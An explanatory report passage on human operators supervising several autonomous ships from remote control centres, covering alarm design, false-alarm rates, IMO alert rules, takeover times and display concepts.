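The slides report no measurements of how operators performed. A chapter by Eitrheim, Hurlen and Hepsø in *Safety by Design* likewise draws on conceptual design work. The petroleum projects are therefore useful for their questions and layouts, but they don't provide a number of platforms per operator that could be converted into a number of ships. Platforms also stay in one place, so their operators have one less thing to track.

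### The SEAMLESS demonstration

The SEAMLESS partners carried out their exercise in the Oslofjord in late May 2026 and, according to MacGregor's *SEAMLESS DUC1*, presented it in Horten on 3 June. Under their plan, a full display replaces a reduced one when a ship is in difficulty, and another crew takes over if several ships need help at once.

Published accounts support only part of this. SINTEF's summary describes an autonomous voyage that remote operators monitored. *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026), from the European logistics organisation ALICE, reports that visitors saw a mobile version of the control room and how the ROC worked with autonomous vessels and the project's other systems. Much of the day was about cargo, including an autonomous container crane and software for planning voyages and transport.

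SINTEF's article goes further, claiming the exercise showed that managing several vessels in one fleet is feasible in real-world conditions. Neither account gives the number of ships per operator or response times, and neither describes a ship getting into difficulty during the exercise or one crew transferring ships to another. The change of display and the transfer may well work, but so far the partners have only described them. CORDIS's *Safe, Efficient and Autonomous*, the European Commission's page on the project, listed a hazard analysis of remote operation before the demonstration, but no study of how operators performed.

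A more convincing test would stage problems on two ships at once without telling the operators when to expect them. The researchers would record how long the operators took to notice each problem and to act on it, and how long the other ships went unwatched. They would also time how long the second crew needed to understand the ships it received, because a transfer helps only if the new crew is ready before a ship needs action.

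### Design tools

A fleet overview addresses the largest delay in the drone experiment, which came from operators not realising that a vehicle needed help. In *Supervising the giants of the seas*, Wahl (2019) designed one for Rolls-Royce and concluded that the most important thing to show was whether each ship was working normally. His design also included a way to assign a ship to a remote-control station, and he added a map view after testing the first version. Workboat365 reports that Massterly and Kongsberg are developing a "traffic light" display that needs little attention and a dashboard for each ship.

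A green light means only that the automation has not found a problem. If a ship's software has mistaken a tug and its barge for two separate vessels, the ship's light will stay green. The overview should also show when each ship will next need a decision and when the operator last checked it. The time since the last check would help the operator notice a ship she has neglected because it never causes trouble.

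When several ships need help, a priority queue can rank them. It should rank them by how soon harm could occur, not by which ship asked first. Suppose Yara Birkeland asks for help with a job that will take four minutes and can wait for twenty. Just afterwards, Therese needs two minutes of work within the next five. If the operator takes them in order of arrival, she will finish with Therese after six minutes, which is too late. If she starts with Therese, she will finish both jobs in time.

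The software that orders the queue may misjudge how long a ship can wait. The queue could also distract the operator. One version of the drone software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. Participants using it became fixated on improving the schedule, and in the harder session, drones that needed attention went unnoticed for significantly longer than with the most automated version (p = 0.046). With three people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it's a good reason to keep the queue short and to avoid rearranging it while the operator is working on a ship.

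Resumption cues help an operator pick up where she left off. When she leaves a ship, the system could keep her last command and any unfinished tasks on its display, such as "slowed for ferry, restore speed at 10:15". When she returns, it could list what changed while she was away. A timer should alert her if she doesn't come back, since there was no such reminder for the forgotten drones.

The capacity gained from good cues depends on how much of each interaction the operator spends working out the ship's situation again. If cues cut the interaction time in the earlier example from 3 minutes to 2.5, the basic fan-out would rise from 5 to 5.8. This increase would be a poor reason to add another ship, because nobody has measured the time saved in a ROC, and the operator could use that time to check the ships she already has.

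A company could prevent some critical passages from overlapping by letting only one of an operator's ships enter a harbour or narrow channel at a time, while the others wait in open water. If two ships each spend 20% of their time in such passages at random, the passages will overlap 4% of the time, or about two and a half minutes per hour. A timetable can reduce that to almost nothing on a normal day. Fixing one conflict in the drone schedule sometimes created another, so a planner should resolve most conflicts before the watch begins. The operator then needs only a simple rule for delays, such as which ship has to wait. Limiting passages in this way makes some ships late, and it does not prevent encounters with dinghies or engine faults.

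Reserve staff deal with the overlaps that remain. In one control room that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator monitors the fleet when the main operator is busy with a critical event, but participants thought this might stop working with larger fleets. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has proposed a senior role that involves managing a fleet and taking direct control on demand, but one person cannot do both at once without leaving part of the fleet unwatched. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo gave some support for keeping capacity in reserve, as they suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum.

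If problems are independent, sharing one reserve operator between two desks looks efficient. With three ships per desk, each desk would have two or more ships in need 10.4% of the time, so both would need the reserve at once only about 1% of the time. With the shared problems in the earlier example, this rises to about 8% overall, and to about 80% during the tenth of the time when conditions are bad. The SEAMLESS plan to transfer ships to another crew has the same weakness if that crew is watching ships in the same fog.

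A reserve crew responsible for a different stretch of coast would more likely be free, although it would know less about the local waters. Fallback states can also give operators more time, and Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* treats the ability to bring any vessel into a safe state as essential for larger fleets. But ships can only wait where there is room for them. A company should therefore set the number of ships per operator by the worst conditions it intends to sail in, and keep some ships in port when the forecast is worse.

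## How alarms call attention back

Nobody can watch three ships closely for a whole shift, so a ROC needs a way to call the operator back when something changes. An alert is any signal from the system that calls for her attention, and an alarm is one of the more urgent classes of alert. People in process plants and many engine rooms use "alarm" for nearly every alert, so alarm counts from those places include many minor messages.

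### From threshold to response

Suppose a battery on Marit is slowly overheating. A sensor measures its temperature, and when the reading passes a threshold, software classifies the problem by urgency and alerts the operator with a message and a tone at the desk. The operator then has to notice the alert, interpret it, and acknowledge it, usually by pressing a button that also stops the sound.

In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) saw several of these steps fail in a simulated control room for MUNIN, an early European project on uncrewed ships. Four master mariners and an engineer took turns in the roles, with one operator monitoring six ships. Each ship had nine panels, marked with green, yellow or red flags. Alarms sometimes failed to appear or came too late for the operator to react properly. One operator missed an alarm while absorbed in other tasks, and a participant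 thought they would probably miss any alarm without sound. Even when participants noticed a flag, its colour did not show how fast the situation was getting worse. With five participants and unfinished software, the trials cannot show how often such failures would happen.

Man and colleagues concluded that thresholds from a ship's bridge may not suit a control room ashore, where people need more time to understand the situation. If Marit's battery warms by half a degree per minute and shuts down at 60 °C, an alarm at 57 °C leaves six minutes before the shutdown. An operator who needs ten minutes would have to get the alarm at 55 °C. But the lower threshold will also produce more alarms for batteries that would have cooled on their own.

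An operator can acknowledge an alarm without understanding what caused it. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reconstructs the near-loss of the cruise ship Viking Sky in March 2019 from interim findings. Between 5 and 9 a.m., the ship's four diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm near the Norwegian coast, the generators shut down automatically and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board. The 18 alarms had a common cause, but each looked like a sensor fault on its own because it cleared so quickly. An alert system could count such repeats and raise a single, more urgent alert about the pattern.

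### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate alarm will usually be false if the danger is rare enough. Let p be the share of checks in which there is real danger, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is:

true alarms ÷ all alarms = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose the software checks for a collision risk a million times, and the risk is real in 1 check out of 10,000. That makes 100 checks with a real risk and 999,900 without one. With a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software gives 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the alarms are true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and raises the share of true ones to 9%. Raising the hit rate to 100% would hardly change the share of true alarms in either case.

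Designers can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the software misses more real dangers. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, raising the threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase the share of dangers missed from 1% to 6%.

A second, independent sensor is a better remedy. If a radar and a camera each have a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the alarm sounds only when both detect a danger, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.01% while the hit rate drops only to 98%. About half of the alarms are then true. The gain would be smaller in practice because sensors are rarely fully independent. Heavy rain, for example, can cause errors in both.

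If the software checks each of three ships once a minute, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 1.8 false alarms per hour. That is a light load by industrial standards, but 99% of the alarms are false, so operators in a ROC can learn to ignore alarms even when there are few of them.

### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. An operator who did this with the collision alarm above would ignore 99 out of 100 alarms, including nearly all of the real ones. This is an extrapolation, because the alarms in the experiment were true far more often.

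Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means leaving the system alone while it is silent. In a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, people tracked a target while an automated aid monitored a system for them. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and did more harm to overall performance. A designer who accepts many false alarms to avoid a few misses may therefore lose much of the intended benefit.

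False alarms don't always make operators less responsive to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied this in real air traffic control in 2009. Nearly half of the alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones. They were already following the traffic on radar, which probably helped them judge each alert quickly. An operator who has been looking at another ship when an alarm sounds doesn't have that advantage.

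In another laboratory study, *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. varied the share of relevant alarms (2%, 6% or 10%) and how often alarms appeared (every 1, 4 or 8 seconds). The frequency of alarms affected how well people detected the relevant ones, but the share of relevant alarms did not. All three shares were low, though, so the result does not rule out a benefit from making most alarms relevant.

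Ship crews regard most alarms as unimportant. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, asked 65 watchkeeping officers on 15 ships about the ten alarms they typically encountered most. Only 29% of these required any action. Bridge officers said they read and quickly forgot 32% of them.

### Nuisance alarms and floods

A nuisance alarm is one that needs no response. It may be false, or it may correctly report something the operator already knows or cannot change. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Process engineers usually set the threshold at more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

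Alarm floods often start with one fault that sets off alarms in every system depending on it. The Nautical Institute's *Clearing the confusion* gives the example of jammed satellite navigation. Many bridge instruments use satellite navigation for position or time, so they all sound alarms at once, and the crew may have to acknowledge each one differently. In a ROC, jamming in the Oslofjord could set off the same alarms for every ship there.

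Schliemann-Haug and colleagues analysed engine-room logs from eleven ships, with more than 40 million recorded events. The number of alarms in a ship's worst ten minutes ranged from 21 to 4,691. Of the engineers, 38% said that during large upsets they always had to accept alarms without time to read them. On one ship, two engineers had to stop all other work to silence the alarms. A flood of alarms can also keep engineers from noticing that an expected alarm is missing, such as one from a safety system that failed to operate.

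A few faulty signals cause many of the alarms. The ten most frequent alarms accounted for between 12% and 90% of the total on each ship, although the process industry's target is no more than 5%. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the crew spent seven days on the top ten and dealt with six of them, which had produced about 21% of the ship's alarms over six months. For some, the crew only had to top up a tank. Two came from valves installed the wrong way round, which made the controller do the opposite of what it should, and deleting those alarms would have left the fault in place.

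### Where the rate limits come from

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published the best-known limits in 1999. They apply per operator, not per machine.

| Situation | Alarms per 10 minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
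| Normal running | Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| After a major upset | Over 100 | Excessive, and operators are likely to abandon the system |

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) traces the guide back to a survey for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes in control rooms. The limits therefore began as a judgement about what plants ought to achieve, and most of the evidence about what people can handle came later.

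Some of the evidence for limits on alarm rates comes from videos of plant operators in realistic simulators. Reising, Downs and Bayn estimated in 2004 that an operator needs about 49 seconds per alarm during an upset. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each alarm takes up 49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds, which allows about ten alarms in ten minutes. This agrees well with the limit for upsets but does little to explain the limit for normal running, where one alarm every ten minutes would take up only 8% of the operator's time. The limit for normal running has to be based on the operator's other work.

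Researchers at Louisiana State University tested the limits, as Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports. Students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at twenty. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the delay. Professional operators then worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They spent about 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue. The researchers called the EEMUA limits conservative, but their participants only had to answer alarms. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, which seems to describe the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm per minute.

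The alarm target for upsets is hard for plants to meet. Of the 37 operator consoles that Reising and Montgomery studied, about a third met the target for normal running, but only two came close to the target for upsets. Twenty-four had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The consortium behind the study included Honeywell, which sells control systems, and consortium members said that their better consoles were over-represented.

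*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for the classification society Lloyd's Register, shows how far ships' bridges are from these limits. Observers on a modern passenger ship counted 352 bridge alarms in just under 16 hours, or nearly four every ten minutes. They counted 163 in 2 hours and 41 minutes during a quiet night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. The officers, who steered mainly by looking out of the windows, guessed that there had been 50 to 70.

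The Gibraltar rate is about ten alarms every ten minutes. If a ROC forwarded alarms at that rate from three ships to one operator, she would get about thirty every ten minutes, the rate at which the professionals in the experiment fell behind, and she would have no windows to look out of. EEMUA's target for normal running would allow each of the three ships only one alarm every half hour, so a company can't simply copy a ship's alarms to the shore.

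### The IMO classes and the MASS Code

IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009) divides alerts into four classes by urgency. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example for an uncrewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery, needing immediate action | Fire in the battery room |
| Alarm | A condition needing immediate attention and action to keep the ship safe | Steering failure in a channel |
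| Warning | Not immediately hazardous, but may become so if nobody acts | Battery slowly warming |
| Caution | Less serious than a warning, but still out of the ordinary | One of two position receivers has stopped |

These definitions describe the ship's condition and don't account for how long the operator needs to respond. The warming battery is a warning for an engineer who can walk to it in two minutes, but it may need to be an alarm for an operator ashore who is busy with another ship.

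Chapter 13 of the MASS Code adopts these classes through the basic principles of IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010). Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Sound should lead her to the display she needs to deal with the problem. Operators should be able to silence or acknowledge a task's alerts only from the desk responsible for that task, but other desks may show them. The master should receive alerts at all times.

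For remote and autonomous ships, the chapter also says the system should raise an alert when a ship enters a fallback state or cannot reach one, when it loses a backup, or when a critical system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Failures in the ROC itself, such as a loss of power or communications, need alerts too. A desk that handles several ships should sort alerts by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another desk. Any abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. That rule suits fog or a failed network, provided the system sounds one alarm for all the affected ships instead of one for each.

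Under the Code, if nobody acknowledges the first fire alarm, a second should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. Fires should also be detected and confirmed by independent means, which is the two-sensor remedy for false alarms. Both measures would be useful for other serious alarms.

Chapter 13 calls for as few alerts as possible but sets no maximum rate. The bridge with 352 alarms already complied with the 2010 standard that the chapter builds on, so compliance alone will not prevent overload. The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA, 2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alerts has rejected the standard's approach and concluded that a better one is needed. IMPA campaigned for this change, but the recordings support its complaint. A ROC should set its own maximum alert rate per operator and measure actual rates against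 it.

### Sound, speech, vibration and light

A light or a message on a screen can stay on until the operator is ready, but she has to be looking roughly toward it to notice it. Sound reaches her wherever she is looking. Speech can name the ship and the problem ("Therese, steering failure"), but it takes a few seconds to hear and competes with radio calls and conversation. Vibration, for example from a wristband, reaches one operator without disturbing the rest of the room, but can carry only a few distinct messages.

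In 2006, Burke, Prewett and colleagues combined 43 studies that added either sound or vibration to visual signals. Both made people faster and improved their overall performance, but neither reduced errors. Sound helped most when people had a single task, with an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. Vibration was more effective when people had several tasks (0.77) or a high workload (0.84). Vibration is therefore promising for an operator supervising several ships, though few of those studies resembled a long watch with rare alerts.

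Sound works badly when designers overuse it. Schliemann-Haug reproduces a letter from the captain of a large cruise ship whose navigation alarms sounded on twelve displays at once, slightly out of step. The alarms reached 85 decibels on a bridge where the captain had calculated a maximum of 70. During arrivals, they went off every 10 to 15 seconds, and the helmsman could not always hear orders. Crews had previously put tape over the speakers. On the other ship, the researchers could not tell whether 50 of the 352 alarms came from the radar or the electronic chart, partly because the sounds were similar.

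For alarms in a ROC, it seems sensible to use a short tone that indicates the alarm's class, followed by the ship's name in speech. Cautions can appear silently. No study seems to have compared these combinations among operators who supervise several real ships.

### Graded alerts and the timing of interruptions

A likelihood alert shows how probable a danger is, instead of only whether the evidence has passed a threshold. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alerts in 1988 and found that people could use the extra information without neglecting their main task.

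Suppose the software in the collision example grades its alerts, using the strict threshold for "likely" alerts and the looser one for "possible" alerts. In a million checks, it gives about 1,094 likely alerts, of which 94 are true, and about 9,000 possible alerts, of which 5 are true. The possible alerts account for 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the detected dangers. They could appear silently on the ship's display, for the operator to see when she next looks at it. However, operators would probably learn to ignore them and would then miss those five dangers.

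Timing also matters, because an alert interrupts whatever the operator is doing. In a 2006 study by Bailey and Konstan, people doing ordinary office tasks on a computer took 3% to 27% longer and made twice as many errors when an interruption came in the middle of a task instead of between tasks. Interrupting an operator halfway through a course change can do more harm than interrupting office work, but so can delaying an alert.

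The system can safely hold back an alert only if there is time to spare:

longest safe delay = time until harm − time the operator needs − safety margin

If a warming battery will shut down in 15 minutes and the operator needs 8 minutes to respond, a 3-minute safety margin means the alert can wait up to 4 minutes for her to finish her current task. A steering failure in a channel leaves no time to spare, so the alert should interrupt her immediately. Because the estimates of the time available and the time she needs may be wrong, the system should delay only warnings and cautions, and show them silently during the delay.

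### Can the operator be idle until called?

Some designs expect the operator to do something else, or rest, until she gets an alert. There are some good reasons for this. People are poor at watching for rare events, so having someone watch a quiet screen may add little safety. A rested operator with few distractions may also respond better to alerts.

On many ships, engineers already leave the machinery unattended for hours and return when an alarm sounds, including at night. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that the share of nights without an alarm ranged from 6% to 70% across five such ships, so engineers on some of them rarely had a night without an alarm. This practice is a weaker precedent for navigation than for machinery, because a temperature sensor can detect an overheating pump, but no single sensor can detect that a navigation system has misinterpreted the traffic around the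 ship.

Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels" to make remote supervision safer. The ship's software would estimate how long the operator needs to prepare to take control and adapt the ship's behaviour accordingly. An operator already following the situation may need seconds, while one busy with another ship may need minutes. Under this proposal, the ship should never hand control to an unprepared operator. This is a design concept without test results.

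The main argument against relying on alarms is that the system does not detect all of its own failures. If it classifies a tug and its barge as two separate vessels, it will raise no alert, so an idle operator has no chance of catching the error. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues compare working by alarm to driving a car without windows and relying on lane-departure warnings, and consider it a poor use of a person.

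Whether an operator should watch the ships or wait for alerts depends on what share of failures the system detects. Suppose an operator who watches catches 30% of the failures that raise no alert and responds in time to 95% of alerts. An operator who waits for alerts catches no silent failures but, being fresher, responds in time to 98% of alerts. If the system detects 99% of failures, the watching operator lets 5.7% of all failures through and the waiting operator 3.0%. If it detects only 80%, the figures are 18% and 21.6%. With these invented numbers, watching is safer when the system detects fewer than about 91% of failures.

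The percentage of failures that an alarm system detects is very hard to establish, because the alert log leaves out the failures the system missed. A log without surprises therefore doesn't prove that coverage is good. Companies would have to look for missed failures by reviewing recordings of voyages and introducing faults in a simulator.

The MASS Code calls for "an appropriate and effective watch" but does not specify whether waiting for an alert could count as one. Relying on alerts is reasonable for machinery with well-understood faults, and perhaps for a ship in open water that can stop safely by itself. Near other traffic or close to land, the evidence does not support leaving the operator idle. Even in open water, the operator should regularly compare the camera picture with the software's list of nearby vessels, because no alert will sound when the list is wrong.

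## From alert to action: rebuilding the picture in time

After an alert, the ship keeps moving while the operator works out what is wrong. At 12 knots, the ship covers about 120 m in 20 seconds, 370 m in a minute, and a nautical mile (1,852 m) in five minutes. Whether the operator acts in time depends on how long she needs, how early the alert came, and what the ship does in the meantime.

### The steps of an intervention

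Suppose Therese is heading for a group of dinghies at 12 knots when an alert sounds. The operator is at another desk, on the phone about Marit. These times are invented:

| Step | What happens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the workstation | She ends the call and moves to Therese's desk | 10 s | 62 m |
| Orienting | She checks where the ship is, how fast it is going and who has control | 15 s | 93 m |
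| Understanding | She works out which boats matter and what they will do next | 60 s | 370 m |
| Deciding | She compares slowing down with turning | 20 s | 123 m |
| Acting | She enters the command and the link carries it to the ship | 10 s | 62 m |
| The ship's response | The ship loses speed or starts to turn | 60 s | 370 m |
| Total | | 175 s | 1,080 m |

Therese would slow down during the last step, so it would cover somewhat less than this. But if another ship were approaching head-on at 12 knots, the gap between them would shrink by more than a nautical mile. The steps also overlap in practice, and an operator who decides too early may have to look again.

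Moving the operator's chair closer to the desk could save ten seconds at most, while a display that explains the situation could save much of the minute she spends understanding it. Neither change affects how quickly the ship responds, which depends on its weight, speed and thrusters, and on the wind. The alert therefore has to sound at least 175 seconds, plus a margin, before the last moment a manoeuvre could still work.

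Alert logs can understate these times. If the operator acknowledges the alert as soon as she sits down, the log shows a response after 10 seconds and leaves out the 165 seconds that follow.

An operator ashore probably takes longer to understand a situation than an officer on board. In a thesis on highly automated road vehicles, Mutzenich (2022) expects remote operators to start with less situation awareness than a person inside the vehicle. A watch officer on the bridge already knows the weather, the ship's motion and roughly what traffic is around.

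### Gamers and navigators in a simulator

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), the most direct experiment on remote ship operators, found worse performance with three vessels than with one. In a simulator, 32 people intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover, so they had to detect the second problem themselves. The experiment varied five factors and assigned the conditions at random.

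| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Gamers or navigators | Both groups had skills that transferred, and neither did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse without it |

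The study had 32 participants and five factors with two conditions each, which make 32 combinations. It can therefore compare roughly half of the participants with the other half on any single factor, but it has very few people for testing how factors combine. It can show the direction of an effect better than its size.

*Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the effect of skill depended on the number of vessels and on decision support, in ways that favoured the gamers. It also reported that the effect of monitoring time depended on time pressure. The published summary omits the gamers' advantage and calls the effects of monitoring time minor. Neither version gives a company enough reason to recruit gamers or to dismiss the effects of long watches.

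Monitoring time had only a small effect, even though much of the decline in laboratory vigilance tasks occurs within half an hour. One possible reason is that participants in a simulator expect something to happen, whereas an operator who has supervised quiet ships for eight months has much less reason to. Everyone also did the handover first, so any difference between handover and takeover could come from practice.

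Participants did better with 60 seconds than with 20, but that does not show that 60 seconds is enough. After 60 seconds, the operator in the invented example would still be working out which boats mattered. Christensen and colleagues cite initial results by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

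Of the three factors that clearly affected performance, decision support is the easiest for a company to change on an existing ship. Its benefit depends on the advice being right, because automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice too.

### How long ships' captains say they need

Captains already take over ships from junior officers on watch, sometimes after being woken by a call from the bridge. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used these calls as a stand-in for takeover requests from an autonomous ship. They asked 47 master mariners how long it takes them to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide.

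| Situation | Average time needed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | |
| Routine calls | 6.1 min | |
| The most recent emergency call | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| The most stressful call | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

The 47 captains' answers varied widely, up to 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. At 12 knots, a ship covers two nautical miles in 10 minutes. Nine captains said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, and eight of them had last served on container ships, which are fast. Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a ship at 18 knots would travel 1.5 nautical miles before one of these captains was ready.

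A captain's experience had almost no correlation with the time needed (−0.007). A ROC therefore can't assume that its most experienced operators will be ready first, and it should plan for the slow responses rather than the average one.

On average, captains had five minutes to spare even in the most stressful call. Some may have had less, because a slow captain may also have had little time. The researchers suspect that officers often called too late when a collision threatened, because captains most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful kind of call, even though they must have dealt with it many times.

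In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 captains said they got an effective handover from the officer who called them, while only 18 said the messages and alarms on the bridge were effective. Eleven found the alarms ineffective. An officer can mention that the other ship has not answered the radio, or that its last turn looked odd, and the captain can ask questions. When an operator takes over an uncrewed ship, they start with only the information the automation provides.

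The respondents reported these times from memory. All were men, and only 37 answered every question. Wróbel and colleagues sent the invitation through shipping companies and seafarers' associations and asked recipients to pass it on, so the response rate is unknown. The researchers do not consider the sample representative.

The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a seated operator does not have to make. But the captain has only one ship to think about, has felt it moving all day, and gets a briefing on arrival. The walk lengthens the captain's times and these advantages shorten them, so three minutes is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a ROC. It does suggest that designers should plan for operators to need minutes, and should measure their own operators before planning for less.

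### Porathe's proposals for a faster start

The human factors researcher Thomas Porathe has proposed a screen for the first moments after an alert, which he calls a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display". Like his other proposals, it is a design concept. His 2021 paper, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, presents it as desk research, without interviews or tests with operators.

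The screen opens automatically when the ship signals that it needs help. It shows the present situation, with everything the operator needs and nothing else. It also shows the software's interpretation of the situation and its planned action, and offers simple controls for choosing a different one. Porathe limits the screen to decisions about the next one to ten minutes, because the software should handle anything that needs a response within seconds.

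His later sketch shows what this might look like when another ship approaches on the port bow. An orange border marks the alert as a warning that needs no manual action. An icon shows the other ship from the angle someone on the bridge would see it. Next to these, the display shows the weather, the collision rule that applies, and the manoeuvre the software recommends, with alternatives the operator can select with a click. A shrinking red pie chart counts down to when the ship will carry out the manoeuvre on its own.

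The countdown shows the operator how much time she has, which the captains had to find out after they reached the bridge. It has to end while the ship can still avoid the hazard on its own. Suppose the hazard is four minutes away, the ship needs 90 seconds to get clear, and the designer wants a 30-second margin. The countdown can last at most two minutes. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation, the ship will act before she is ready, so the designer has to accept this or have the alert sound a minute earlier.

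Porathe wants the ship to have a plan at all times and to be carrying it out already when the operator arrives. The operator then overrules a working system instead of taking over from one that has given up control. Porathe contrasts this with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the flight management system handed control of a fully automatic aircraft to a relatively inexperienced pilot.

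Porathe doubts that full manual control is realistic for operators who have lost their ship-handling skills. Giving the ship a heading and speed, or dragging points on its planned route, may be safer, with a joystick as a last resort. He also proposes that a ROC schedule a mix of work for each operator, such as port entries with one ship and ocean passages with several, and that each type of work have its own operator readiness level.

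He also proposes running a copy of the ship's software in the ROC, on the same data as the original. If the connection failed, the copy would continue to show what the ship was probably doing. This picture would soon be out of date, but it might keep the operator oriented through a short interruption. It would need to be very clearly labelled as a simulation, because an operator who saw the simulated ship pass a hazard safely could wrongly assume that the real ship had done the same.

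All of this depends on the software diagnosing the problem correctly. If it doesn't detect a problem, the screen never opens. If it detects one but gets the cause wrong, the screen shows irrelevant information, which Porathe acknowledges would slow the operator down. A button that opens the full set of radar, chart and camera displays would let her bypass that screen.

### Experiments on showing the software's reasoning

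Porathe's second aim is a form of transparency, meaning how far the automation shows what it detects, what it plans to do and how certain it is. His sketch for a small ferry in Trondheim shows the software's chosen path as a solid green line, with its certainty given as a number. Dashed green lines show other moves that follow the collision-avoidance rules, and yellow and red lines show moves that break them.

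Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They built the displays in layers, each showing more of the system's reasoning, and applied them to realistic traffic situations. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload.

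The thesis presents these results as support for transparency. The experiment found no effect on workload, which is encouraging because a designer might fear that extra layers would burden the operator. The layers could still slow the operator down, since people can take longer to read a display even when they rate it as no more demanding. The navigators' task was to interpret the display, which corresponds to the understanding step, so the experiment does not show how much sooner an operator would turn a real ship.

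Results outside shipping are less favourable. In one set of experiments with a software agent, access to its reasoning did not improve awareness, trust or performance on a second task. When the added information was ambiguous, people decided faster and performed worse, which suggests they had stopped checking. In tests with people controlling several small drones, an automated assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, awareness or trust, although participants seemed to prefer having it.

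In trials on the water by Christensen and colleagues, described below, software explained its choice of manoeuvre to an operator in about 50 words. At four words per second, that takes about 12 seconds to read, during which a ship at 12 knots covers about 75 m. The five operators who took part preferred short phrases. They also found they were dividing their attention between the map and the camera picture, and asked for the hazard's label, distance and direction to appear on the picture. They wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it.

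Results from five people in one scenario can only suggest what to test next, but their requests fit the order of the steps. The first screen should show who has control, where the hazard is, and what the ship is doing about it. The reasons for the ship's plan can be one click away, for an operator who has time to question it.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe operator actions concentrate in handovers and emergencies. It proposes software that adapts the content and timing of its explanations to the operator's current state. This could reduce how much operators have to read, but a screen that changes its contents from one emergency to the next may be harder to learn. A fixed first screen seems the better choice until someone compares the two.

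### What a fallback state buys

If the operator cannot be ready in time, the ship has to give her more time. A fallback state, such as moving slowly or holding position, does this by delaying harm. How much time this gains depends on whether the hazard is also moving. The following times assume a hazard one nautical mile ahead and ignore the time the ship needs to slow down.

| What the ship does | The hazard is a rock | The hazard is a ship approaching at 12 knots |
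|---|---|---|
| Continues at 12 knots | 5 min | 2.5 min |
| Slows to 4 knots | 15 min | 3.75 min |
| Stops | No limit, if it does not drift | 5 min |

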